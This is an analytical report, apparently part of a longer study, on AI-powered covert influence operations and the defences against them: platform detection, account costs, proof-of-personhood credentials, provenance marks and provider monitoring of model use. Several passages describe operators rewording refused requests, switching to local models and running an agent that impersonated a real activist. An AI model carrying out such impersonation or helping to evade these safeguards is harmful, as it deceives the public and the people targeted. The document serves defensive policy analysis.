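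The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Klinger, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains that public data includes politicians' posts, while non-public data can show what people were exposed to. Exposure data would be especially useful in the harbour case because it could show whether real residents saw the fake residents' posts.

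| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests | The same, if they also belong to a research institution |
| Main conditions | Disclose funding, protect personal data and study risks to society that the law covers | The same, and publish the results free of charge |
| Who approves the researcher | The platform handles the request | A national regulator |

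These conditions come from the *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, and from European Commission guidance (2025). The conditions could keep non-public data from a volunteer group like the one that tipped off Anthropic about the Central African Republic. Researchers studying a campaign aimed only at Kenyans might also struggle to show that it posed a risk in the EU.

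The system for non-public data is still new. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them. The Commission has already enforced the rule on public data by fining X, which it found had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data themselves. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or contracts to ban this kind of collection.

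In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under its strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Researchers could therefore eventually request data from an AI provider as well as a social network, although private conversations would need much stronger protection than public posts. This will probably be too slow to expose the harbour campaign before the vote, but it could help researchers build better detectors for the next campaign.

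### Who is still watching?

The US government has cut much of its monitoring of foreign influence operations since 2025. In February of that year, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared leads with social media companies. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials said this work had led to censorship of Americans. Platforms can still search their own data, but they have lost a source of intelligence about who might be behind a suspicious network.

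Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in early 2025. This probably matters less for finding coordinated accounts, because fact-checkers judge whether claims are true, and Meta still removes networks of fake accounts. In November 2025 the European Commission, by contrast, announced a centre for democratic resilience, where EU countries can share warnings and expertise about foreign manipulation. If one country's investigators recognised the harbour contractor's methods, they could warn the others, but the platform would still have to find the thirty accounts.

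## Would identity checks, costlier accounts and changed incentives work better?

A platform wouldn't need to find the thirty fake residents if the contractor couldn't create them or afford to keep replacing them. The contractor can switch models in an afternoon, but the campaign will still need accounts, readers and money.

Schroeder and colleagues build much of their defence programme around those needs. They don't expect it to stop every AI swarm, and aim to make campaigns more expensive, more complicated and easier to discover. Apart from continuous detection of coordinated accounts, their main proposals are:

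| Proposal | Effect on the harbour campaign | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified but anonymous posting | Every fake resident needs a real person's credential | Mostly on ticketing, dating and video-call services |
| Small subscription fees | A large network costs more than a single account | X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year in 2023 |
| Passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device | The contractor finds it harder to hijack a popular local account | Common, but usually optional |
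| No revenue for fake engagement, and less weight for it in rankings | Likes from fake residents no longer push a post up the feed | Advertising companies refuse to pay for some fake traffic |
| "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm | Neighbours see a warning next to the retired teacher's posts | Still a proposal |
| An AI Influence Observatory | Other towns learn about the contractor's methods | Still a proposal, though AI companies publish their own cases |
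| Warning audiences in advance | Residents know that a crowd of neighbours may be fake | Google has tested short videos on YouTube |

Schroeder and colleagues' June 2025 draft proposed the Observatory as a UN-backed body with rotating delegates from member states on its board. Some of those states would presumably have been running influence operations themselves. In the version published in January 2026, the Observatory is a network of academic groups, charities and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports, which regulators could use to justify sanctions. This design seems more likely to survive political pressure, but without a central authority the network may struggle to get data from companies that don't want to share it.

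### What a thousand accounts cost

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers get around this with SIM farms, which use thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes for customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of what they charge, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Average prices for the year to July 2025 ranged from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

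A network's yearly bill also depends on how long its accounts survive:

yearly cost = accounts × price of one verification × (365 ÷ days an account lasts).

The index doesn't track what happens to accounts after they're sold, so the lifetimes in this table are assumptions. The costs are for a network of 1,000 accounts.

| Country | One verification | Accounts last a year | Accounts last 30 days | Accounts last a week |
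|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $60,000 | $257,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $39,400 | $169,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $3,160 | $13,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $1,220 | $5,200 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $970 | $4,200 |

Raising the British price of an account to the Japanese level would multiply a campaign's bill by 49, and cutting an account's lifetime from a year to a week would multiply it by 52. Doing both would multiply it by about 2,600, from $100 to $257,000, so costlier accounts and faster detection work much better together than either does alone. Having to replace accounts often also leaves a campaign active for less of the time.

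These figures cover only the text message. An operator also needs software, internet connections that hide where the accounts are run from, and time to make the accounts look ordinary. Some verifications also fail: when the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for failures, a 21% success rate would raise the price of 1,000 accounts at the American average from $260 to about $1,240. Buyers can also skip verification, because a growing number of websites sell ready-made accounts, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026).

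High account prices in one country may not protect its voters. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, but a campaign aimed at Japan can use Facebook accounts registered in Russia. On WhatsApp and Telegram, however, users can see an account's phone number, and a foreign number looks odd in a local group. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying local accounts, though the prices don't identify the buyers.

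Labels showing an account's country could extend this protection to other platforms. When X introduced them in November 2025, users noticed that some popular accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump were based abroad. But many sellers in the Cambridge study also offer ways to disguise an account's location.

### Closing the SIM farms

Governments can also go after the sellers. In October 2025, police from Austria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia broke up one SIM-farm business with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts* reports that they seized about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, and CyberScoop reports that they found hundreds of thousands more cards. Investigators linked the business to more than 49 million accounts. No AI provider could remove that many fake accounts by closing a customer's subscription.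 However, police linked this business to fraud and extortion, not specifically to political campaigns.

Britain has passed a law making it a crime to own or supply a SIM farm (equipment that holds many SIM cards) without a legitimate reason. The law received royal assent in April 2026 (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*), and the government planned for the ban to start six months later, with unlimited fines in England and Wales. Some honest businesses use this equipment, so the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) includes guidance on legitimate uses.

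Sellers can move their business abroad. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from elsewhere. A British ban may similarly raise the price of British numbers without much affecting the price of a fake X account.

Price is also a poor defence against a small campaign. The contractor's thirty residents would cost $3 at the British price and $148 at the Japanese one, and neither amount matters if the shipping company is paying €200,000. To stop thirty accounts, a platform needs a limit that a campaign can't easily pay to get around.

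### How can someone prove they are human without giving their name?

Proof of personhood is meant to provide such a limit. A platform that demanded passports could also keep the contractor to one account, but it would learn every resident's name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. The cryptography behind it goes back to the 1980s. Adler and colleagues argue that AI has made the credential urgent, because models can now imitate people on video and solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but they can't turn up in person at an office.

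Such a system has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites can trace what that person does with it, even if they work together. One way to build it is as follows:

1. A resident shows the issuer a passport or lets it scan her iris. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of the number to its list of valid credentials.
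2. When she joins the town's online forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym:

   pseudonym = H(secret number, name of the forum).

H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
3. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that her secret number matches an entry on the list without revealing which one.

If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse the request. If the forum bans her, she can't return under another name. Her phone produces a different pseudonym for the local newspaper's website, so the two sites can't use the pseudonyms to link her accounts.

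Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls access to the internet, but this lets one person obtain several credentials. If the forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open three accounts. The contractor would then need ten people to create thirty residents, and 334 for a network of 1,000 accounts. A country could run such a network, but a small agency would find it difficult.

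### Credentials for rent

The contractor doesn't have to employ those ten people if it can pay strangers for their credentials. The best-known example involves World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises with a metal sphere called an Orb. Sam Altman, who co-founded World, also heads OpenAI. *Personhood credentials* has three co-authors who worked at OpenAI, but it doesn't endorse any particular system.

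In 2023, people in China, where World did not operate, were reportedly buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. World said the main problem was the sale of verified IDs through unofficial apps. ForkLog reports that World put the number at a few hundred and admitted that its precautions did not fully protect against collusion.

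Even a credential that people can buy would be a bigger obstacle than a text message. At $30 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $30,000, about 115 times as much as 1,000 American phone verifications. If a platform banned a credential, the operator would have to find another person, not just another phone number. But $30 was the price in a small market, and it could rise if platforms came to rely on the credentials or fall if selling them became a routine source of income in poor countries.

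Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to open accounts and then hand the accounts to bots. An issuer can make this harder by asking holders to prove every few months that they still control the credential. Replacing lost or stolen credentials is a more awkward problem. Easy replacement lets people sell a credential and report it lost, but if replacement is hard, someone who loses their phone could lose access to every service that requires a credential.

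People may also lend credentials to their own AI agents, which Adler and colleagues consider useful. A website could confirm that an agent acts for a real person and recognise when several agents have the same owner. But the credential can't show who writes the posts, because a person could open an account and let an agent run it. Proof of personhood therefore limits how many accounts one person can have, which helps against faked agreement but not against AI-written text. It also wouldn't have exposed the staff of the Russian front organisation in Dark Clark, because they were real people.

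### From concert tickets to video calls

World has mostly spread through services where fake users cost somebody money. In 2025 it reserved tickets to a singer's concerts in Guatemala for people with a World ID, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as credentials expand*. In April 2026 it announced new or expanded arrangements with companies including Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) notes that it has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up.

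The company behind World then decided to charge businesses for checks and reduce its presence in most countries, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. Investors still seem interested, as World's foundation raised $52 million in July (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October, World launched tools for banks that can also verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). None of this shows how well such credentials would work against political campaigns, where the person selling a credential may never learn what the buyer does with it.

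X uses a lighter check. When it suspects that a bot runs an account, it asks the user for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, which unlock a phone with a face or fingerprint. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead. Checking only suspected bots spares most people any inconvenience, but the check tests just whether a person is present. Unless X also compares faces, one employee could wave for all thirty residents. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly fake such videos.

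### Who loses from identity checks?

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees often struggle to get one. If 2% of the harbour town's 10,000 residents couldn't obtain a credential, a forum that required one would exclude 200 real people to keep out 30 fake ones. The forum could instead make credentials optional and label verified accounts or rank them higher, but readers might then assume that any unlabelled account is a bot.

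Dissidents can lose more than access to a forum if they are identified. Even a credential that hides a critic's name perfectly can frighten them into silence if they don't believe that it does. Browsers and phones also leave traces that can identify someone. A resident who opposes the harbour but works for the port may trust a platform that never asks for her identity more than one that promises not to keep it.

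Issuers would also gain a lot of power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to its opponents or block the equipment needed to issue them. National Defense University's *The Orb's Eye* warns that whoever controls World's scanners could track and profile people across borders. Regulators have taken such risks seriously. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that had banned World or taken enforcement action against it.

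Adler and colleagues also note that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use. If platforms accepted every government's credentials, a state that ran influence operations could issue them to a million fake citizens, while honest refugees couldn't get them. Platforms would have to decide which governments to trust, which is an odd role for a private company.

Given these drawbacks, requiring proof of personhood makes sense only where having many accounts gives someone an unfair advantage, such as in online petitions and public consultations. In 2017, bots sent the American telecoms regulator nearly 18 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet companies should treat all traffic equally. A consultation on the harbour could accept one response per credential and still offer a paper form to people without one. Requiring a credential to post anything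 anywhere would burden honest users much more.

### Marks on pictures

Unlike identity checks, which apply to accounts, provenance marks apply to the content itself. The two main kinds are watermarks, which are hidden signals that an AI model adds to its output, and signed records, such as those that follow the C2PA standard. To create a signed record, a camera or editing program calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. If someone changes the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

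A signed photograph of an oil spill in the harbour is fairly good evidence that a particular camera took it and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the caption is true. The contractor could post a genuine photograph of another harbour, or point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake photograph.

A missing signature proves little while most cameras don't add one. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs are fake and none of the fakes has a false signature. If 5% of the genuine photographs are signed, the unsigned ones include 500 fakes and 475 genuine photographs, so an unsigned photograph has a 51% chance of being fake, barely more than the 50% chance before anyone checked. If 95% of the genuine photographs were signed, the chance would be 95%. The value of a missing signature therefore depends almost entirely on how many honest people use signatures. Even if most did,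 genuine photographs from witnesses with old phones would look suspicious.

Watermarks have a similar weakness because people can remove them, and anyone running certain open-source models can delete the code that adds them. Adler and colleagues also point out that watermarks would be useless against a group of AI-run accounts that shared selected posts from real people and produced no content of its own. The thirty fake residents could share the angriest comments from real neighbours, for example.

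### Do limits on sharing and reach work?

Platforms can also reduce a campaign's reach without identifying the people behind it. They can make posts harder to pass on, change how they rank them, or block paid promotion. Some of the best evidence predates ChatGPT. Twitter and WhatsApp reported the results of their own changes. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on two experiments during the 2020 American election and published them in *Science* in 2023. The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied a Facebook ban on advertising by fake news sites.

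| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Twitter prompted people to add a comment before reposting (2020) | About 20% less sharing |
| WhatsApp let users forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had already spread widely (2020) | 70% fewer such messages |
| Facebook removed reshared posts from participants' feeds for three months (2020) | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; no detectable change in political attitudes |
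| Facebook and Instagram showed participants the newest posts first for three months (2020) | Less time on the platforms but more untrustworthy content; no detectable change in political attitudes |
| Facebook banned advertising by fake news sites | Sharing of false stories about vaccines fell by 75% compared with Twitter |

A modest cut in sharing can make a large difference to a story that is close to going viral. If each share leads to r further shares on average, and r is below 1, then

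total shares = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

When r is 0.9, one post leads to ten shares in total. A 20% cut reduces r to 0.72 and the total to 3.6. If r starts at 0.5, the same cut reduces the total only from 2 to 1.7. If r starts at 1.5, the cut reduces it to 1.2, and the post keeps spreading, but more slowly.

This suggests that friction would do most to stop a campaign from spreading beyond its own accounts. It would do less to stop the fake residents from replying directly to neighbours, and it would also slow a genuine warning about an oil spill. Twitter withdrew its prompt after a couple of months, saying the prompt hadn't encouraged people to add much context.

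The two Meta experiments found no change in attitudes, but they could have missed one because they lasted only three months and measured averages over thousands of people, most of whom had probably seen little covert propaganda. During the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, according to research cited by Schroeder and colleagues. That research also found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but an average could hide an effect on the few people who saw the most.

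### Platforms that profit from fake users

Platforms have mixed incentives to make any of these changes, because fake accounts can bring in revenue. Real users also can't easily switch to a platform with fewer fake accounts, because they can't tell how many of the accounts around them are fake. Indicator's *2025 the year tech embraced fakeness* argues that companies such as Meta and Google are also poor judges of how others use their AI tools, because they want as many people as possible to use them.

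Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic and to stop paying for engagement that comes from swarms. If a platform refused, advertising markets and app stores could drop it. They recognise that governments could use such powers to punish platforms they dislike, and that politicians often benefit from manipulation, so they want the rules to cover parties and officeholders.

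Cutting off revenue would hurt people who run fake accounts for a share of advertising income, but not the harbour contractor, who is paid by the shipping company, or Russian state media. Giving fake engagement less weight in rankings would affect all of them. Ten euros can buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments, according to COTSI's *Methodology*, which describes how the Cambridge index works. Buyers can therefore get prominence very cheaply in a feed that counts every like equally. If the feed ignored likes from new or suspicious accounts, the contractor's purchases would be worth less, while a real newcomer would lose only a little influence for a few weeks. A platform can make this adjustment on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

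### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Roozenbeek and colleagues, including researchers at Google, tested it in 2022 with short YouTube ads that explained tricks such as emotional language and false choices. When YouTube asked viewers a test question within a day, they were about 5% better at recognising the trick than people who had not seen the ads.

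That is a small gain, but a video can reach millions of people cheaply. The gain is also only in spotting tricks in a quiz, which may not make anyone less likely to believe or share a post. The harbour campaign would be harder to recognise, because a friendly retired teacher with accurate facts about lorries doesn't need emotional language or false choices. Residents would have to learn that apparent agreement can be fake, and to give less weight to how many strangers seem to share a view.

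Some people could take that lesson too far. In their 2025 draft, Schroeder and colleagues warned that campaign operators could spread more distrust by exploiting the alertness that prebunking creates. The contractor could accuse the harbour's real supporters of being bots, and neighbours could stop believing that a fisherman who honestly opposes the harbour is a real person.

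## What still works when a campaign is spread across many models, accounts and people?

So far, one contractor has run thirty fake residents from one place. A more careful contractor would divide the work so that nobody could see the whole campaign, and could do this in four ways:

- Use several AI providers, so that one company sees the residents' biographies and another sees their posts.
- Run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider sees anything.
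- Spread the posts over more accounts and platforms, so that each platform has only a few residents to compare.
- Recruit real people to post, some of whom may not know whom they are working for.

Each of these tactics hides the campaign from a different observer. Using a local model doesn't hide thirty linked accounts from a platform, and recruiting real residents doesn't hide the instructions from a provider whose model drafts their posts. Olejnik and colleagues point out that when a campaign spans several platforms, outside researchers and journalists may be unable to see how its accounts relate to each other, and that important signals may become clear only after the campaign has ended.

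### Where blocked work goes

Displacement occurs when a blocked activity moves to another model, account or place. It can happen within one company, as when the man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. It can also happen between companies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that year came from "A2Z", its name for a group it had already banned.

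Nobody knows how often operators switch to a local model, because providers can't see them after they do. Bans can still disrupt a campaign that returns, as they did with Stop News, but a provider that measures its success by the number of accounts it closes will overestimate how much propaganda it has prevented.

### The campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the plan called for negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped asking.

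At the end of the month the user returned with a status report and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The report covered five of the plan's six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also listed the campaign's hashtags, one of which meant roughly "right-wing symbiont".

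OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes accusing Takaichi of far-right connections. Almost nobody had seen them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

The refusal therefore deprived the operators of one tool and delayed them by at most a couple of weeks. The platforms did more damage to the campaign, and they could do it whichever model had written the posts. Seeing the user's requests did let OpenAI connect a set of obscure memes to Chinese law enforcement, but that depended on luck. If the user had polished the report with a local model, or if OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, OpenAI would have known only about a plan.

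The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and described an effort far larger than the Takaichi campaign. According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators were active on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones. Teams in the province had reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, open-weight Chinese models that they ran themselves. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it fits the evidence that the campaign's posts did not come from OpenAI's models.

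Even with so many staff, accounts and models, the operators attracted few readers. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

The harassment of dissidents is more worrying because it only has to affect one person. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted his account, and the lookalikes appeared in search results instead. In another case, operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Adding friction to sharing would do nothing to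 stop either tactic. Hui Bo needed a platform that checked mass complaints before acting on them.

### What can a model on an office computer do?

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four models small enough to run on a good home computer. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

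Olejnik wrote eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate, and gave each model 180 discussions from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. In one setting, the persona replied to the original post. In the other, it replied to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. This produced

8 personas × 180 discussions × 4 models × 2 settings = 11,520 replies.

The models refused none of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 for how well their replies matched the persona's style, tone and politics. The design of the persona mattered more than the choice of model, so a government would achieve little even if it could withdraw one of these models.

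The far-left and far-right personas wrote extreme replies more often when they had to answer a counter-argument. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument.

These results are better evidence that the models follow instructions than that they write good replies. A language model did all the scoring, and it was a version of one of the four models tested. The replies were short and in English, and Olejnik did not test whether they persuaded anyone. The models were also bad at keeping to the target length. In the simpler setting, none came within 20% of it more than a quarter of the time, though a contractor could fix that with a few lines of code.

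Newer open-weight models do not always comply as readily, as Quelle and colleagues found when they tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it or try another. Olejnik notes that by 2025, well-funded groups could run open-weight models with around a trillion parameters on their own machines.

Operators who avoid commercial models lose more capability on some tasks than on others. The loss is probably slight for short comments written in an invented persona's voice, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a much smaller open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Planning and running a whole campaign without supervision is harder, and only the strongest models in Anthropic's tests could do much of it. Commercial safeguards are therefore likely to matter for longer against operators who want an agent to run the campaign than against those who only want text.

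Many covert operators have relied on somebody else's servers, although Olejnik argued in 2025 that they could not because the company might expose them. The Russian, Iranian and Emirati operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have since described all used hosted models, and the Chinese teams seem to have mixed hosted and local ones. Providers can report only on their own customers, so their cases don't show how many operators shared Olejnik's view.

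Providers can't see how local models are used, so someone else has to find the posts. Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that are too consistent, keeping exactly the same opinions and manner in every conversation. But the study had no human accounts for comparison, and a real person who has complained about the same issue for years may be just as consistent. Olejnik also suggests acting against account farms, scheduling tools and the proxy networks that disguise where accounts are run from. This suggestion is firmer because a downloaded model doesn't replace any of them.

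### Separate accounts, one playbook

Investigators can connect people who seem unrelated. In Anthropic's case GTG-84006, the users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic still linked them to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of them worked for the council's official media.

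They used the same agent platform, called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. Each workspace on it kept long-term memory files with instructions on managing accounts and avoiding detection, and the same playbook appeared in all of them. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the memory as "strategic base data" so that others could reuse it.

The platform supported more than propaganda. One user had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told the agent it was now that person, and had it hold live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know about the impersonation. The operation also used roughly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, it collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by details such as city, political alignment and arrest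 history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures spread but not the danger to people in Iran named in such files.

The shared platform gave defenders three advantages. A provider that found one workspace could search for the same banned words or instructions in others, even if their users had signed up separately. The memory files showed the purpose of requests that might have looked innocent on their own. And because every workspace depended on Claude, Anthropic could interrupt them all at once. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it connected the accounts, but the common playbook probably helped a great deal.

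These advantages depended on everyone using the same provider. Memory files are text, so a user can copy them to another company's model. If half the workspaces had run elsewhere, each company would have had half the evidence and no obvious reason to ask for the rest. Providers could reduce this problem by exchanging distinctive phrases from the playbooks they find, which would reveal much less about customers than exchanging conversations. Providers still couldn't have closed the television and radio stations the council already used to reach its audience. Anthropic also couldn't establish how much the group's leaders controlled, although committee approvals and references to a contract suggested that they assigned the work.

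The parts of a divided campaign usually have to share something, or they stop being one campaign. For the harbour contractor, this could be the list of talking points, the date of the vote or the invoice to the shipping company. Using more accounts doesn't remove the need for any of these.

### Is it deception if the people are real?

Suppose the contractor gives up on fake residents and releases a phone app for people who oppose the harbour. One evening it sends 300 of them a notification that the council is wavering. Each opens the app, finds an AI-written comment in something like their own style, and posts it with two taps. Every account belongs to a real resident who opposes the harbour.

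*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for this combination of real, verified accounts and centrally directed text that AI varies for each person. Parts of it have existed for years. Act.IL, an app that organised supporters to amplify political messages, operated until 2022. A newer product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user to post, and investigative reporting has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

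There is a good case for calling this organising. Political groups have long told supporters what to say and when. It helps people who struggle to write, or who write in a second language, express opinions they already hold. Citizens compete for attention with advertisers and influencers, and pooling their efforts resembles joining a union. In a dictatorship, people may be safer posting at the same moment as thousands of others than posting first.

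Critics reply that participants approve opinions instead of forming them, and that readers mistake one organiser's message for many independent judgements. Kunst and colleagues think the main wrong may be this concealment of the source. They set four conditions that would all have to hold for the case for empowerment to be credible:

1. Poorly funded groups can use the system on much the same terms as rich ones.
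2. Participants can see who is giving the instructions, who is paying and why.
3. Participants can change the text substantially before posting it.
4. The operator is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

Kunst and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems fail all four. That may be too sweeping, because they rely partly on promotional material and acknowledge that users can edit drafts. Ordinary politics also fails the first condition, since rich parties can afford more leaflets and staff. Whether the residents know who gives the instructions is more fundamental. If the app openly names the shipping company as its owner, the residents are willing allies. If the app is instead presented as belonging to a group called Friends of the Bay, the contractor has deceived the residents as well as their readers.

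AI can also hide the fact that a letter-writing campaign was organised. A councillor who receives 300 identical letters knows that somebody organised them and can weigh them accordingly. If AI rewrites each one, the letters look as if 300 residents each decided to write independently. The residents may be sincere, but the councillor can no longer tell how much effort or independent thought went into the letters. A line in each letter naming the organisation that supplied the draft would restore most of that information without stopping anyone from writing.

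Rules aimed at fake accounts miss all this because the residents would pass any identity check. The drafts may also fall within the AI Act's exemption for edited text if an editor reviews them. Kunst and colleagues therefore want to regulate the organiser, which they call a coordination hub. A hub would have to register like an American political action committee, which raises and spends money on elections, if it wrote or selected the content, centrally decided timing and targets, and was paid by a political actor for doing so.

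This avoids punishing residents for what they post, and a company that sells its app openly is easier to find than a hidden network. But the payment test leaves a large gap, because a movement or wealthy individual that built its own app would have no client, and coding agents have made such apps cheap to build. The harbour contractor might also argue that a shipping company is not a political actor. Requiring any hub to name whoever funds it would close more of that gap, although small volunteer groups would need an exemption.

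### Staff who don't know their employer

A front organisation hides its client by employing real people. Dark Clark, for example, hired researchers in Latin America who didn't know they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny notes that Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. Salaried staff can produce original research and meet local contacts, which a network of new accounts can't easily do, but one case doesn't prove that this is why the operation reached Category Five.

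Borrowing real experts' names takes less effort. Brandt reports in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the International Burke Institute, another Russian front, listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations among its affiliates. None of them had heard of it. An editor could have found this out by writing to any of the three.

Hired staff can also become witnesses. Unlike the contractor's AI agents, a researcher might question who is funding the work and take a payslip to a newspaper. Each employee makes the campaign more credible but also increases the risk that someone exposes it.

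### How the measures compare

The table rates each measure against four arrangements of the same campaign.

| Measure | One operator on one closed model | Several models, some local | Real volunteers with their own agents | Front organisation with hired staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Partial: refusals slow operators, who then reword their requests | Weak: refused work moves to another model | Weak: each volunteer asks for an ordinary post | Weak: people do much of the work |
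| Action logs | Good, if the provider examines them | Partial: they cover only the hosted models | Weak, unless one hosted system supplies the drafts | Partial: internal reports can reveal who is in charge |
| Shutdown | Partial: production stops until the operator finds a replacement | Weak: local copies keep running | Weak: it cuts off volunteers one at a time | Weak: the staff can carry on |
| Bans | Partial: they reach companies better than states | Partial: the same law applies, but evidence is harder to get | Partial: they can reach a hidden sponsor | Partial: the front has staff and bank accounts, but its controllers may be abroad |
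| Platform detection | Good against large networks | Good against large networks | Weak: real movements look the same | Weak: there may be few fake accounts to find |
| Identity and cost measures | Partial: large networks pay more, small ones hardly notice | Partial, for the same reason | None: every volunteer is real | None: the staff are real |

Logs are rated good because of cases such as the French advertising agency, whose 70 fake news sites Anthropic traced to one customer. The rating is conditional because of the UAE operation, which ran for hundreds of sessions with its mission written in a file. In the second column, the Takaichi campaign supports the low ratings for scope limits and shutdown, and the 200 accounts that platforms removed support the high rating for detection. In experiments, however, detectors missed many accounts that had learned to hide, and thirty well-managed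 residents would be much harder to find than a thousand hastily managed ones.

The ratings for volunteers are the least certain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not described any operation made up of volunteers who each ran their own agent. These ratings are extrapolated from the MEK-linked case, in which separate users shared a platform, and from apps like LogiVote. The detection rating has better support, because Pacheco and colleagues' method also picked out real movements, such as gun-control campaigners.

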